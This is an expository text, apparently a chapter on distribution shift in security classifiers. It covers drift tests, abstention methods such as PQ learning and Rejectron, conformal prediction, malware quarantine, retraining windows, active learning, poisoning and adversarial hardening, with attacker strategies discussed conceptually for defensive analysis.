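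If a provider ran this test on each of 1,000 features, it would get about 50 false alarms when nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 5% to 0.005%. This raises the required gap only from 6 points to about 10.

Testing features one at a time can miss a change in how they combine. Suppose "invoice" and "attached" each occur in half of all messages, always together in old mail and never together in new mail. Each word is as common as before, so no test on a single word will find a difference. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), which evaluates tests for online retail, describes an alternative called *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which can respond to any difference in the joint distribution. MMD compares the average similarity of two old messages, of two new messages, and of one old and one new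 message. If nothing has changed, the mixed pairs are about as similar as the others. To see whether a difference could be due to chance, one shuffles the messages between the two groups many times and recalculates the difference each time.

One can also train a classifier on half of the data to tell old messages from new ones, then test it on the other half. If it gets 540 out of 1,000 right, something has probably changed, since guessing would get at least that many right less than 1% of the time.

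### Watching the model's outputs

If a spam filter flagged 10% of mail last month and 2% this month, the provider can tell that something has changed without comparing a thousand word counts. Under label shift, this check is enough in principle, because the share of flagged messages changes whenever the share of spam does, provided the filter flags spam more often than legitimate mail.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proposes a middle option, testing for changes in how much each feature contributes to the model's predictions. In the spam filter, a word's contribution is its weight times its count. A change in words that the filter ignores therefore doesn't set off an alarm, but two changes that cancel out in the total score still can.

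In *Failing Loudly* (2019), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared many of these methods on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They altered the test images in ten ways, such as by adding noise, rotating them, turning them into adversarial examples or removing images of one class. The table shows how often some of the methods detected the change, averaged over all the alterations.

| What the test compares | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
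|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's probability for each class, one class at a time | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, one at a time | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Compressed images, using MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Only the predicted class | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Accuracy of a classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The classifier's own probabilities, which a deployed model already produces, worked best overall, but detection rates varied widely with the type of change. With 10,000 images, the best method always detected heavy noise, but it detected missing images of one class 70% of the time and faint noise only 10% of the time. It also did worse when the change affected only some of the images. With 1,000 images, it detected 84% of changes that affected every image, but only 54% of those that affected one image in ten.

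These were artificial changes to small images, so the percentages may not carry over to other data. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* reproduces the 2019 detection rates for Kolmogorov–Smirnov and MMD tests before turning to retail data. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares four tests on the internal features that a classifier calculates just before its final decision. It also examines whether the same test performs differently across software libraries.

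Rabanser and colleagues did not offer their method as a defence against attackers. Reducing an image to ten class probabilities discards most of the information in it, so an attacker can easily change the inputs without changing the probabilities. A spammer has a strong reason to do this because he wants his messages to get the same scores as legitimate mail, and the filter's outputs look more normal the better he succeeds.

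An alarm also doesn't mean the model has become less accurate. In the 2019 study, the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits set off an alarm because the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, which had no noticeable effect on accuracy. With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the cases that look most clearly new and checking the model on those. This meant labelling only about one in every 100 to 1,000 of the new cases. The result works better as a warning than as an estimate of overall accuracy, because the strangest cases may also be the hardest.

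The results also depend on how often a provider tests and what it compares new mail with. A provider that tests every day at a 5% false alarm rate will get about 18 false alarms a year. If it compares each week's mail only with the week before, it can miss a gradual change. When the mail shifts by 2 points a week, each weekly difference will usually stay below the 6-point limit, even though the total change after ten weeks is 20 points. Comparing new mail with a fixed reference set avoids this.

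### Changes that no unlabelled test can detect

A newsletter that users once wanted can become spam to them while its text and frequency stay the same. The distributions of the filter's inputs and outputs then don't change either.

No test can detect this change without labels, for the same reason that no filter could tell the two QR code futures apart. Any set of messages is equally likely whether or not users changed their minds, so the test raises an alarm with the same probability in both cases. A test with a 5% false alarm rate detects the change 5% of the time, no matter how many messages it checks.

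For the same reason, one generally can't estimate $\lambda$, the joint-error term in the earlier bound, without new labels. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes a different term from a related bound by changing how the learner trains, but $\lambda$ remains. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) notes that labels are often unavailable after deployment, so many methods infer drift from changes in the inputs. These methods can detect concept drift only when the inputs change too.

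With labels, the provider can monitor the error rate itself. Suppose the filter normally misclassifies 2% of mail, and an employee checks 500 randomly chosen messages a week. The employee will find 10 errors a week on average. If 20 or more errors trigger an alarm, a false alarm occurs about once in six years. If the error rate doubles to 4%, each weekly check has a slightly better than even chance of triggering the alarm, so the provider will usually notice within two weeks.

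Labels collected in the normal course of business are less reliable than labels from a random check. A lender has to wait months or years to learn whether its borrowers repay, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

### Spotting a single unfamiliar case

Tests on batches can't identify which messages are new. *Out-of-distribution detection* scores how unfamiliar each case is, so the system can set unfamiliar ones aside. Rabanser and colleagues trace a simple version to Hendrycks and Gimpel, who treated a low probability for a classifier's top class as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Later methods combined several networks or trained the model on examples of outliers.

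These methods can work well when unfamiliar cases look unusual, but they fail when an attacker finds an ordinary-looking input that the system gets wrong. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Beyond Perturbations* with SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to decline to classify an image. They trained it on eight lower-case letters and tested it on a mix of lower-case and capital letters. It declined 46% of the images, almost all of them capitals, and had an error rate of only 0.8%.

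They then replaced the capitals with images from a simulated attacker, who had found one misread image of each letter and made 3,000 near-copies of it, slightly changing a single pixel each time. SelectiveNet declined to classify only 24% of the images, and its reported error rate was 77%. Half of the test images were ordinary letters, on which it made almost no mistakes, so the 77% probably refers to the attacker's images alone. No single copy looked suspicious, so only someone who compared the images could have noticed that thousands were nearly identical.

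### Declining with a guarantee

Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a method that looks at all the new cases together. In their framework, *PQ learning*, $P$ is the old distribution and $Q$ is the new one. The learner gets labelled cases from $P$ and unlabelled cases from $Q$, and produces a rule and a set of cases on which to use it. They judge the learner by the share of new cases that are in the set but that the rule gets wrong, and by the share of *old* cases left out of the set.

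If all the new cases are of an unknown kind, the learner should decline all of them, so we can't require few refusals on new cases. We count refusals on old cases instead, because a learner that declines a lot of familiar mail is needlessly cautious.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a rule $h$ on the labelled old cases.
2. Search for another rule in the same class that agrees with $h$ on every old case but disagrees with it on as many new cases as possible.
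3. Decline all cases on which the two rules disagree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the remaining cases until no such rule disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new cases.

The algorithm isn't given the true rule, but that rule is one of the candidates in step 2 because it fits all the old labels. So when the search ends, $h$ disagrees with the true rule on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the new cases. Rejectron also never declines an old case it trained on, so it will rarely decline another case from the same source.

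This avoids the impossibility results, which apply to a learner that must classify everything. In the QR code example, Rejectron would find two rules that fit all the old mail, one that flags QR codes and one that lets them through, and would decline to classify messages with QR codes. It would then make no errors on those messages in either future, but a person would have to read a fifth of the mail.

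For a class with VC dimension $d$ and $n$ cases from each source, let

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, Rejectron declines at most a share $\varepsilon^*$ of old cases and errs on at most $2\varepsilon^*$ of new ones. With $\delta = 0.05$, getting $\varepsilon^*$ down to 5% takes about 38,000 cases from each source for a single cut-off, and about 60 million for a rule that weights 1,000 words. Much of this data requirement is unavoidable, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that errors and refusals together can't in general shrink faster than $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ measures the complexity of the rule (1 for a single cut-off) and $n$ is the number of cases from each source. Without distribution shift, the error can shrink roughly as $d/n$.

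The share of new cases that the learner declines is at most $\varepsilon^*$ plus the *total variation distance* between the two sources, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any set of cases. If old and new mail have nothing in common, this distance is 1, and the learner may decline everything. A tighter bound applies to kinds of mail that were rare but not absent in the old mail. If Portuguese messages become 50 times as common and the learner declines 0.1% of old mail, the Portuguese messages it declines make up at most 5% of new mail.

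The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows $h$ and picks the new cases to defeat it, because the learner decides what to decline only after seeing them. If a spammer sends one misclassified message a million times, step 2 can easily find a rule that differs from $h$ on that message. But the provider has to collect a batch of mail before it can run the check. For messages that it must deliver immediately, it could run the check every night and remove spam afterwards.

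The method also assumes that labels don't change, so it can't help with the newsletter that users no longer want. And it assumes that some rule in the class is perfect. If the best rule gets 2% of both old and new cases wrong, no method can guarantee that both errors and refusals stay below $\sqrt{0.02/8}$, or 5%. Finally, step 2 requires finding the rule with the fewest errors on an artificial set of labels, which is NP-hard even for some very simple classes.

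Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using abstention as a substitute for collecting more representative data. A system trained on few faces with dark skin may abstain on those faces much more often than on others.

### Rejecting the whole batch

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, required less of the learner in order to get faster algorithms. Their learner may reject the entire new dataset, but if it accepts, it must have low error on the new cases. It must also accept with high probability when the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones. A learner can meet both requirements and still reject a million messages over a harmless difference.

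One of their algorithms calculates the averages of all products of up to $k$ features, on old and new data. If any of these averages differ noticeably, it rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree $k$ to the old labels and uses the polynomial's sign as its rule. This works for any true rule that lies between two polynomials that are close together on average over the old data. The squared gap between the polynomials is itself a polynomial, so if the averages match, the gap is also small on the new data. (Strictly, this takes products of up to $2k$ features, a detail that changes the cost but not the idea.)

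The algorithm needs no assumption about the new inputs, but its guarantee requires the old ones to follow a known and simple distribution, such as independent coin tosses or a bell curve in every direction. Word counts follow neither of these. Even when the requirement is met, the algorithm can be slow, because 1,000 yes-or-no features have about 41 billion products of four different features. For some classes of rules, no fast algorithm exists. Klivans and colleagues proved that the time required grows exponentially with the number of features for monotone rules, under which adding a suspicious word can never turn spam into legitimate mail.

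Several papers from 2026 extend both frameworks. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved that rejecting whole datasets is computationally no easier than declining individual cases when nothing is assumed about the old inputs. A learner that rejects a dataset has found some difference, perhaps slight, between the old and new data. By combining many such differences, a learner can divide the inputs into regions and decline those where nearly all cases come from the new data.

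Because declining individual cases was already known to be hard, this means that rejecting whole datasets is probably intractable, even for rules that add up word weights, unless one makes assumptions about the old data. But an efficient algorithm for these rules exists if the learner can choose old-style cases and ask for their labels before it sees the new cases.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) made PQ learning much faster for several classes of rules, including lists of alternatives such as "contains 'lottery' and 'transfer', or contains 'prize' and 'fee'". The algorithm repeatedly looks for a region that is far more common in the new data than in the old and declines to predict on the cases in it. Like the 2023 algorithm, it relies on the old inputs having a simple distribution.

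*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) applies the idea to systems that take a series of actions, such as a self-driving car that learned on dry roads and is then driven in a blizzard. The system compares its next action with those of a few alternative policies that also fit its training data, and stops as soon as one of them would act differently. The theory includes only the harm from actions before the stop, so it suits a car that can pull over safely but not one that would have to stop in the fast lane.

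### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives each case a set of possible labels instead of a single one. For a spam filter and a target error rate of 10%, it works like this:

1. Set aside 999 labelled messages that the filter has not trained on.
2. Give each one a strangeness score, such as 1 minus the probability that the filter assigned to the true label.
3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the limit.
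4. For a new message, calculate the score that each label would have, and keep every label whose score is within the limit.

The resulting set may contain "spam", "legitimate", both or neither, and a provider can treat the last two results as abstentions. If the new message comes from the same source as the other 999, the score of its true label is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. That score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, and the set contains the true label at least that often. This guarantee holds however bad the filter is, but not if the source changes.

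Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed adjusting the limit after every case. Let $\alpha$ be the target error rate and $\alpha_t$ the error rate that the method aims for in round $t$. Let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the set misses the true label and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is a small step size. After a mistake, $\alpha_t$ falls and the sets become larger. After a success, it rises slightly and they become smaller.

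Adding up the updates over $T$ rounds shows that the average error differs from $\alpha$ by exactly $|\alpha_{T+1} - \alpha_1|/(\gamma T)$. Since $\alpha_t$ can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1, this difference must shrink as $T$ grows. Once $\alpha_t$ is at or below 0, the set contains every label and can't be wrong, so $\alpha_t$ rises again. Once it is at or above 1, the set is empty and always wrong, so it falls. With $\alpha = \alpha_1 = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.01$ and 5,000 rounds, the average error is within

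$$\frac{0.9 + 0.01}{0.01 \times 5{,}000} = 0.0182$$

of the target, or about 1.8 percentage points. Nothing in this argument depends on where the cases come from, so it holds even if an adversary chooses them.

But the guarantee applies only to the average, so *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the usual one. If 500 of the 5,000 messages are fraud, the method can get all 500 wrong and the rest right and still meet its target exactly. A method that ignores the data can also meet the target by answering "spam or legitimate" nine times out of ten and giving an empty set the tenth time.

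The adaptive method can behave very similarly. Suppose a filter was perfect and very confident on old mail, and then every label flips. The method makes 12 mistakes in a row, which lowers $\alpha_t$ from 0.1 to $-0.008$. It then answers "spam or legitimate" nine times, until $\alpha_t$ has risen to 0.001. Next it gives a single label, which is wrong, so $\alpha_t$ drops back to $-0.008$ and the cycle repeats. Its long-run error rate is exactly 10%, but none of its answers is useful. A provider would at least notice that most answers now included both labels. The method also still needs the true label after every round.

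### Quarantine for suspicious programs

Transcend and its successor Transcendent apply conformal methods to malware detection. When a detector classifies an app as harmless, they check how well the app fits with earlier harmless apps. If it fits worse than nearly all of them, they quarantine it until an expert analyses it. They do the same for apps classified as malicious, comparing them with earlier malicious apps. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) removes sources of bias in the original evaluation, tests Transcendent on five years of malware, and presents the method as practical.

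Whether a quarantine rule is practical depends on how many apps it sets aside. The detector that catches 359 of 1,000 malicious apps a week and wrongly flags 117 of 9,000 harmless ones has an F1 of 0.49. Suppose a rule quarantines 2,000 of the 10,000 apps, including 500 of the 641 malicious apps the detector missed and 100 of its false alarms, but none of the 359 it caught. These numbers are invented and fairly favorable to the rule. F1 on the remaining 8,000 apps rises to 0.82.

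Analysts still have to examine the 2,000 quarantined apps. Kan and colleagues cite a rate of 80 programs a day for an average company. At that rate, analysts get through 560 apps a week and find about 140 of the 500 malicious ones. If the store releases the rest unexamined, half of the malware gets through despite the F1 of 0.82. If it holds them back, it delays more than a thousand harmless apps. Published scores for a detector with a quarantine therefore mean little without the share of apps it sets aside.

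An attacker can avoid quarantine by making the classifier confidently wrong. The app from the earlier example, which steals bank passwords, scores 0.9 on Drebin, below the malware threshold of 1.5. Most harmless apps may score much lower, so a quarantine rule based on the score could catch it. But if its author removes the function that starts it at boot and adds a few that are typical of calendar apps, its score may look normal. Kan and colleagues adapted Transcendent to neural networks by calculating strangeness from the network's final output probabilities. Malware that the network confidently classifies as harmless will therefore also look ordinary by this measure.

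The attacker can also flood the analysts with decoys. If he uploads 10,000 unusual but harmless apps, the quarantine grows from 2,000 apps to 12,000. Analysts who pick apps at random then find only about 23 of the 500 malicious ones each week instead of 140. The decoys are easy to make because they only have to look strange. PQ learning protects honest developers from part of this attack, since the learner declines few of the cases the attacker has left alone, however many others he changes. But it doesn't limit how many of the attacker's own cases the learner declines, and those cases fill the queue.

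## Can retraining keep up, and what protects a system when it cannot?

Once analysts have labelled some of the new cases, a provider can train its filter on them. But if the world keeps changing, those labels start to become outdated as soon as they arrive, so even a provider that retrains constantly has some error it can't remove.

### How many recent examples to train on

Suppose the provider trains on its $w$ most recent labelled messages. If $w$ is small, the filter has an error of roughly $\sqrt{d/w}$ from scarcity, where $d$ measures the richness of the class of rules. If $w$ is large, many of the messages are out of date. Let $\Delta$ be the drift per message, meaning the most that any rule's error can change from one message to the next. The oldest messages in the window are then out of date by about $\Delta w$, and the total is

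$$\text{error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{w}} + \Delta w.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window and the lowest error:

$$w^* = \left(\frac{\sqrt d}{2\Delta}\right)^{2/3}, \qquad \text{error} \approx 1.9\,(d\Delta)^{1/3}.$$

For $d = 10$ and $\Delta = 0.00001$, which is one percentage point per 1,000 messages, the best window is about 2,900 messages and the error is about 0.09. Training on only the last 500 messages gives an error of 0.15, and training on the last 40,000 gives 0.42. The formula ignores constants and leaves out the error that even the best rule would make, so it shows how the error scales but can't predict the error of a real filter.

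| Situation | Best window | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2,900 messages | 0.09 |
| Drift is eight times as fast | 730 messages | 0.18 |
| Every label arrives 5,000 messages late | 2,900 messages | 0.14 |
| Only one message in eight gets a label | 730 labelled messages, spread over 5,800 | 0.18 |

Late labels make all the data in the window older, which adds $\Delta$ times the delay to the error. A retraining schedule has the same effect. If the provider retrains every 2,000 messages, the filter can be up to 2,000 messages out of date, which adds up to 0.02. If only one message in eight gets a label, mail drifts eight times as far between one labelled message and the next. Because the error grows with the cube root of the drift, the drift has to become eight times as fast to double the error, but the provider also needs eight times as many labels to halve it. If mail changes at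 the same pace per day for everyone, large providers have an advantage because they can label more messages per day and so have less drift per label.

Theorists have proved guarantees of this form. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) gives a method for learning rules that add up feature weights when each label may be wrong with probability at most $\eta$. The method's error exceeds $\eta$ by an amount of order $\Delta^{1/3}/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the margin. Achieving an error below $\eta$ is computationally hard even without drift. The method processes the data in blocks of about $\Delta^{-2/3}$ examples, or 2,200 in the example above, which is close to the window from the simple formula.

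If some rule always fits the recent data perfectly, the error from scarcity shrinks as $d/w$. The best window is then 1,000 messages, and the error falls to about 0.02. The provider also doesn't have to know $\Delta$ in advance. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015) describes a method that uses only the data and the class of rules, and works for any sequence of changes. The method stays the same when change is faster, but its guarantee is weaker.

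All of this works best when drift is fairly steady. If a spammer invents a new trick overnight, every old message that resembles it may carry the wrong label, and no choice of window helps until new labels arrive. The spammer can also time his changes to follow each update, so $\Delta$ then depends on the provider's own schedule.

### Which cases to label

Labels are usually the scarcest thing retraining needs, so it matters which cases analysts label. In *active learning*, the system picks them. The most common method, uncertainty sampling, picks the cases closest to the decision threshold. If Drebin flags Android apps that score above 1.5, a label for an app that scores 1.49 is more useful for retraining than a label for one that scores 0.1, which is almost certainly harmless.

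The researchers who followed Drebin from 2014 to 2018 also measured how much several kinds of updating would have helped. The table gives Drebin's F1 averaged over the 48 months. The third column assumes a company can review 80 apps a day, the estimate used earlier.

| Monthly procedure | Apps to review over four years | Days of work | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Label the most uncertain 1% and retrain | 1,993 | 25 | 0.63 |
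| Label the most uncertain 5% and retrain | 10,052 | 126 | 0.70 |
| Label the most uncertain 25% and retrain | 50,355 | 629 | 0.76 |
| Label everything and retrain | 201,490 | 2,519 | 0.79 |
| Quarantine doubtful apps, no retraining | 29,391 | 367 | 0.54 |

Labelling 1% of the apps produced nearly half of the gain from labelling all of them. Labelling them all would have taken almost seven years of daily work, so it wasn't practical for a company of that size. DeepDrebin, the neural network, improved similarly, from 0.49 without updates to 0.82 with every app labelled.

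Quarantine created three times as much work as labelling 5% of the apps and raised F1 by only 0.04, but this comparison slightly understates its value. Quarantine keeps doubtful apps off people's phones until someone reviews them, and a company could also retrain on the reviewed apps, which this test didn't do.

Drebin scored 0.79 even with every label, below the 0.85 it had scored on a random split. Each month brought apps unlike any from earlier months, and retraining can help with those only after they have appeared.

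*Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) also found large gains from a modest amount of expert work. Its detector learned from plentiful but unreliable antivirus verdicts and a few expert ones. At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, it caught 72% of malware without expert review, 77% when experts reviewed an average of 10 programs a day, and 89% when they reviewed 80.

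However, uncertainty sampling can miss malicious apps that score far below the threshold. The bank-password app from earlier scored only 0.9 on Drebin. If many harmless apps score between 1.3 and 1.7, they fill the analysts' queue, and nobody labels the bank app. A provider can guard against this by choosing part of each month's sample at random, which it needs to do anyway to estimate its error rate.

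### How long a reliable label takes

The simulated updates above used labels that had already been collected, but in practice the provider has to wait for them. According to *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020), an expert needs days to weeks to work out which family a malicious program belongs to. Malware authors copy code from each other, which makes the job harder. The survey describes combining the verdicts of many antivirus programs as the only way to get labels on a large scale.

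Antivirus verdicts arrive quickly but keep changing. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) explains that antivirus companies often give a new sample a generic label at first and a more specific one later, once they have written a signature for that kind of threat. Haque and colleagues compared older verdicts on their malicious Android apps with current ones. The number of antivirus programs flagging an app had risen for 91% of the apps from 2013 and fallen for 48% of those from 2017. The comparison covers only apps that at least four programs had already flagged, so it doesn't show how much malware went unflagged at first. Unflagged malware is more worrying, because a detector retrained on such verdicts learns that it is harmless.

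Slow labels also make published results look better than they should. Suppose a researcher simulates a detector that retrains every month in 2017, but uses verdicts collected in 2020. The simulated retraining in March 2017 then uses information that nobody had until much later. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* therefore requires both the training programs and their labels to be older than the test programs. The three conditions for a fair test described earlier cover the age of the programs and the share of malware, but not the age of the labels.

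Some labels never arrive. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and a mail provider that relies on user reports hears little about legitimate mail it blocked.

### When to retrain

A provider can retrain on a fixed schedule or when an alarm signals that the data has changed. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, compared the two on 23,190 malicious Android apps from five families. They sorted each family's apps by date and split them into batches of 50. For each of the 20 ordered pairs of families, their classifiers had to tell the two families apart while the apps of one changed over time.

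Without using labels, their best alarm draws a boundary around the typical apps in one batch and measures the share of apps in the next batch that fall outside it. If that share changes by more than a set amount, the system retrains the classifier and draws a new boundary.

| Neural network | Average accuracy | Retrainings avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once | 82.5% | all |
| Retrained after an alarm | 94.9% | over 65% |
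| Retrained on every batch | 96.7% | none |

So the alarm kept most of the benefit of constant retraining with about a third of the effort. Two other alarms did about as well. Maximum mean discrepancy, the two-sample test described earlier, reached 93.8% and avoided more than 69% of retrainings.

The accuracies are probably too high, because Berruz Chungata and colleagues tuned each classifier on the same apps they tested it on. They acknowledge that the results are an upper bound. They also chose the alarm's settings from among the ones that had turned out to give the best trade-offs, which a company can't know in advance. Telling two malware families apart is also a different task from telling malware from harmless apps, and the data end in 2020. Retraining on every third batch would have avoided about two thirds of the retrainings without any alarm. The study doesn't compare the alarm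 with such a schedule, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from retraining at the right moments.

An alarm based on inputs can't detect when the labels change but the inputs don't, so the safest arrangement is probably to retrain at regular intervals, retrain early when an alarm goes off, and keep checking a few random cases by hand.

A method that adapts well to one collection of apps may fail on another. Haque and colleagues tested CADE, an established method for adapting to drift, on an older set of Android apps and on their own dataset, which covers more years. CADE's F1 score was 0.89 on the older set and 0.44 on theirs. The share of malware it missed rose from 12% to 47%, and its false alarm rate rose from 1% to 17%.

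### Forgetting old threats

Discarding old data, as the window formula suggests, is risky because old threats can return. If a filter trains only on recent messages, a spammer can reuse a trick from three years ago once the last example of it has dropped out of the window.

Neural networks can forget even faster than this suggests. A network trained only on new cases changes the same weights it used for the old ones, and nothing in the new data stops it from overwriting what it had learned. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. A common remedy is *replay*, which mixes a small store of old examples into each update.

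Haque and colleagues measured forgetting by updating a network on their Android apps one year at a time. One task was to identify which of 154 families each malicious app belonged to, and the other was only to tell malicious apps from harmless ones. The table shows F1 after the update for 2024, averaged across all years.

| Training data for each update | Naming the family | Malicious or harmless |
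|---|---|---|
| New year only | 13 | 83 |
| New year plus 200 old examples | 12 | 85 |
| All years so far | 82 | 88 |

The network forgot almost everything about old malware families but much less about how to tell malicious apps from harmless ones. The second task is easier to retain because its two labels never change, and a feature that identified malware in 2016 may still do so in 2024. Performance on the first task collapsed partly because the collection has so little malware for 2024. After the 2022 update, the network trained on new data alone still scored 54. The 200 replayed examples, little more than one per family, were too few to help.

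The conflict with the window formula is smaller than it looks, because a malicious program from 2016 is still malicious and its label is still correct. How common such programs are has changed, and so has what their features imply about other programs. A provider can therefore keep old malware in the training data and give it less weight than recent cases. This takes more computing power, but no new labels.

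### Poisoned updates

A system that learns from incoming data also gives attackers a way to influence it. Kearns and Li proved that an adversary who writes about 4.8% of the training examples can prevent any deterministic rule from guaranteeing an error below 5%. That is about 1,900 examples if the provider trains on 40,000 messages, but only about 140 if it trains on the most recent 2,900. A shorter window keeps the filter up to date but lets an attacker poison it with fewer messages.

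Active learning can make poisoning even easier. Suppose an app store receives 10,000 apps a week and labels the 100 closest to the detector's threshold. An attacker who uploads 100 borderline apps supplies only 1% of the uploads but may supply most of the apps that get labeled. This can work even when every label is correct. If his apps are harmless but share unusual features with malware he plans to release later, the detector learns to treat those features as harmless.

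The store can limit how many training examples come from any one developer and pick some of the examples at random. Before it releases a new version of the detector, it can test that version on a fixed set of trusted cases, including old malware, and it can keep the previous version in case the new one fails. This test catches a poisoned update that damages the detector's general performance. It will probably miss an update that makes the detector fail on a single new kind of malware, because the trusted set contains no examples of that kind.

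### Retraining and hardening together

Drift and deliberate attack usually occur together, but researchers have mostly studied them separately. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Android malware detectors against both. Its dataset contained 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malicious. The detectors were trained on apps from 2021 or 2022 and tested on apps from later years.

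Their simulated attacker is a program that learns by trial and error how to alter malicious apps so that a detector classifies them as harmless. It chooses from a fixed list of changes that leave the app's harmful behaviour intact. The defenders could retrain the detector every month on 400 newly labelled apps, chosen by uncertainty sampling. They could also *harden* it through 15 rounds of adversarial training. Each round trains a new attacker and adds the malware it successfully disguises to the detector's training data.

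The F1 in the table is the area under the curve of monthly F1 scores, as in the earlier tests of Drebin. It is on a scale from 0 to 100 and averaged over the two training years. Attack success is the share of malicious apps that evaded the detector after the attacker altered them, also averaged over time. One attacker had full access to the detector, and the other saw only its verdicts.

| Defence | F1 over time | Attack success, full access | Attack success, verdicts only |
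|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardening | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardening once, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Active learning and hardening every month | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Active learning nearly doubled F1 on ordinary apps but did almost nothing to stop the attacker. Hardening helped against the attacker but did little for F1 on ordinary apps. When McFadden and colleagues applied active learning to hardened detectors, much of the protection wore off because the monthly updates contained ordinary apps and no disguised ones. The combined procedure, which adds a round of hardening to each monthly update using that month's malware, kept nearly all of both benefits.

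The 0.6% is encouraging, but McFadden and colleagues ran the attacks only on malware that every detector had caught in its original form. The share of all malware that gets through is higher, because the detectors also missed some undisguised malware. With an F1 of 49, they missed a lot of it. If precision and recall were equal, for example, they would miss about half.

The attackers in this test had also finished learning before the test period and didn't adapt to the monthly updates. In a separate test, an attacker with full access to the hardened detectors got 9.9% of malware through, and a rival attack method got 16.3% through. Hardening also lowered the average F1 in the first month from 80.4 to 74.8.

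Hardening was much less effective against changes that the detector hadn't been trained on. McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors using half of the attacker's list of changes. An attacker limited to that half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but its success rate rose to 91.3% as the researchers restored the other half in steps. This may be the study's most important result, because real attackers keep adding new methods without telling defenders.

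All of these results come from one collection of Android apps. They also depend on having 400 correct labels a month, in time for each update. An expert who labels 80 apps a day would need about five days to produce that many.

### How fast attackers and defenders move

The attacker that saw only verdicts got 78.8% of malware through within 20 submissions, and averaged 7.4 submissions per app, across all combinations of the detector it practised on and the detector it then attacked. None of the target detectors in that test had been hardened. If a detector answers within a minute, 20 submissions take at most 20 minutes. An expert needs days or weeks to identify a new malware family, and even nightly detector updates are slow by comparison.

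Patching software flaws has the same problem. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in May 2025 that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use by attackers had shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. In 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gave federal agencies two weeks by default to fix recent flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. An agency that met this deadline could still be exposed for well over a week.

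These figures measure different things, so they can't be combined into a single ratio of attack speed to repair speed. But in each case the attacker needs minutes or days and the defender needs days or weeks. Faster retraining narrows this gap but doesn't close it, because the provider can't label an attack before seeing one. During the gap, the damage depends on what an attack can do once it gets past the filter.

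### Protections that don't depend on recognising the attack

Some protections work the same way against new attacks as against known ones, because they restrict what any program, message or user can do and don't depend on identifying the bad ones.

*Least privilege* means giving each program only the access it needs. If a calendar app has no permission to send text messages, it can't run up a bill for expensive ones, even if every detector has classified it as harmless. This depends on somebody knowing what the app needs and on the phone enforcing the limits correctly. It helps less when a program needs dangerous access to do its job. A backup program has to read all of a user's files, so a malicious one can steal them all. Users also tend to grant whatever permissions an app requests.

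*Authentication* establishes who sent a message or made a request. If a company's payment system accepts new bank details only after a call to a supplier's known phone number, a forged invoice fails however convincing its text is. This works only if the attacker doesn't control the supplier's phone or account. Authentication also proves only identity, so a fraudster who registers his own domain can send authenticated mail from it.

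An *allow-list* lets only approved programs run, so, unlike an intrusion detector, it doesn't rely on an estimate of what is normal. It works well for a cash machine, which runs the same few programs for years, but poorly for a mail provider, whose users want to hear from strangers. Someone has to approve every update, and an attacker can still misuse an approved program or tamper with an update before the supplier sends it out.

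*Isolation* limits the damage an attack can do. A company can open every attachment in a separate virtual computer with no access to its files or network, then delete that computer afterwards. This protects the company only if the barrier has no flaws, and people regularly need to move files and information across it. Even perfect isolation doesn't stop an employee from reading a fake invoice and paying it.

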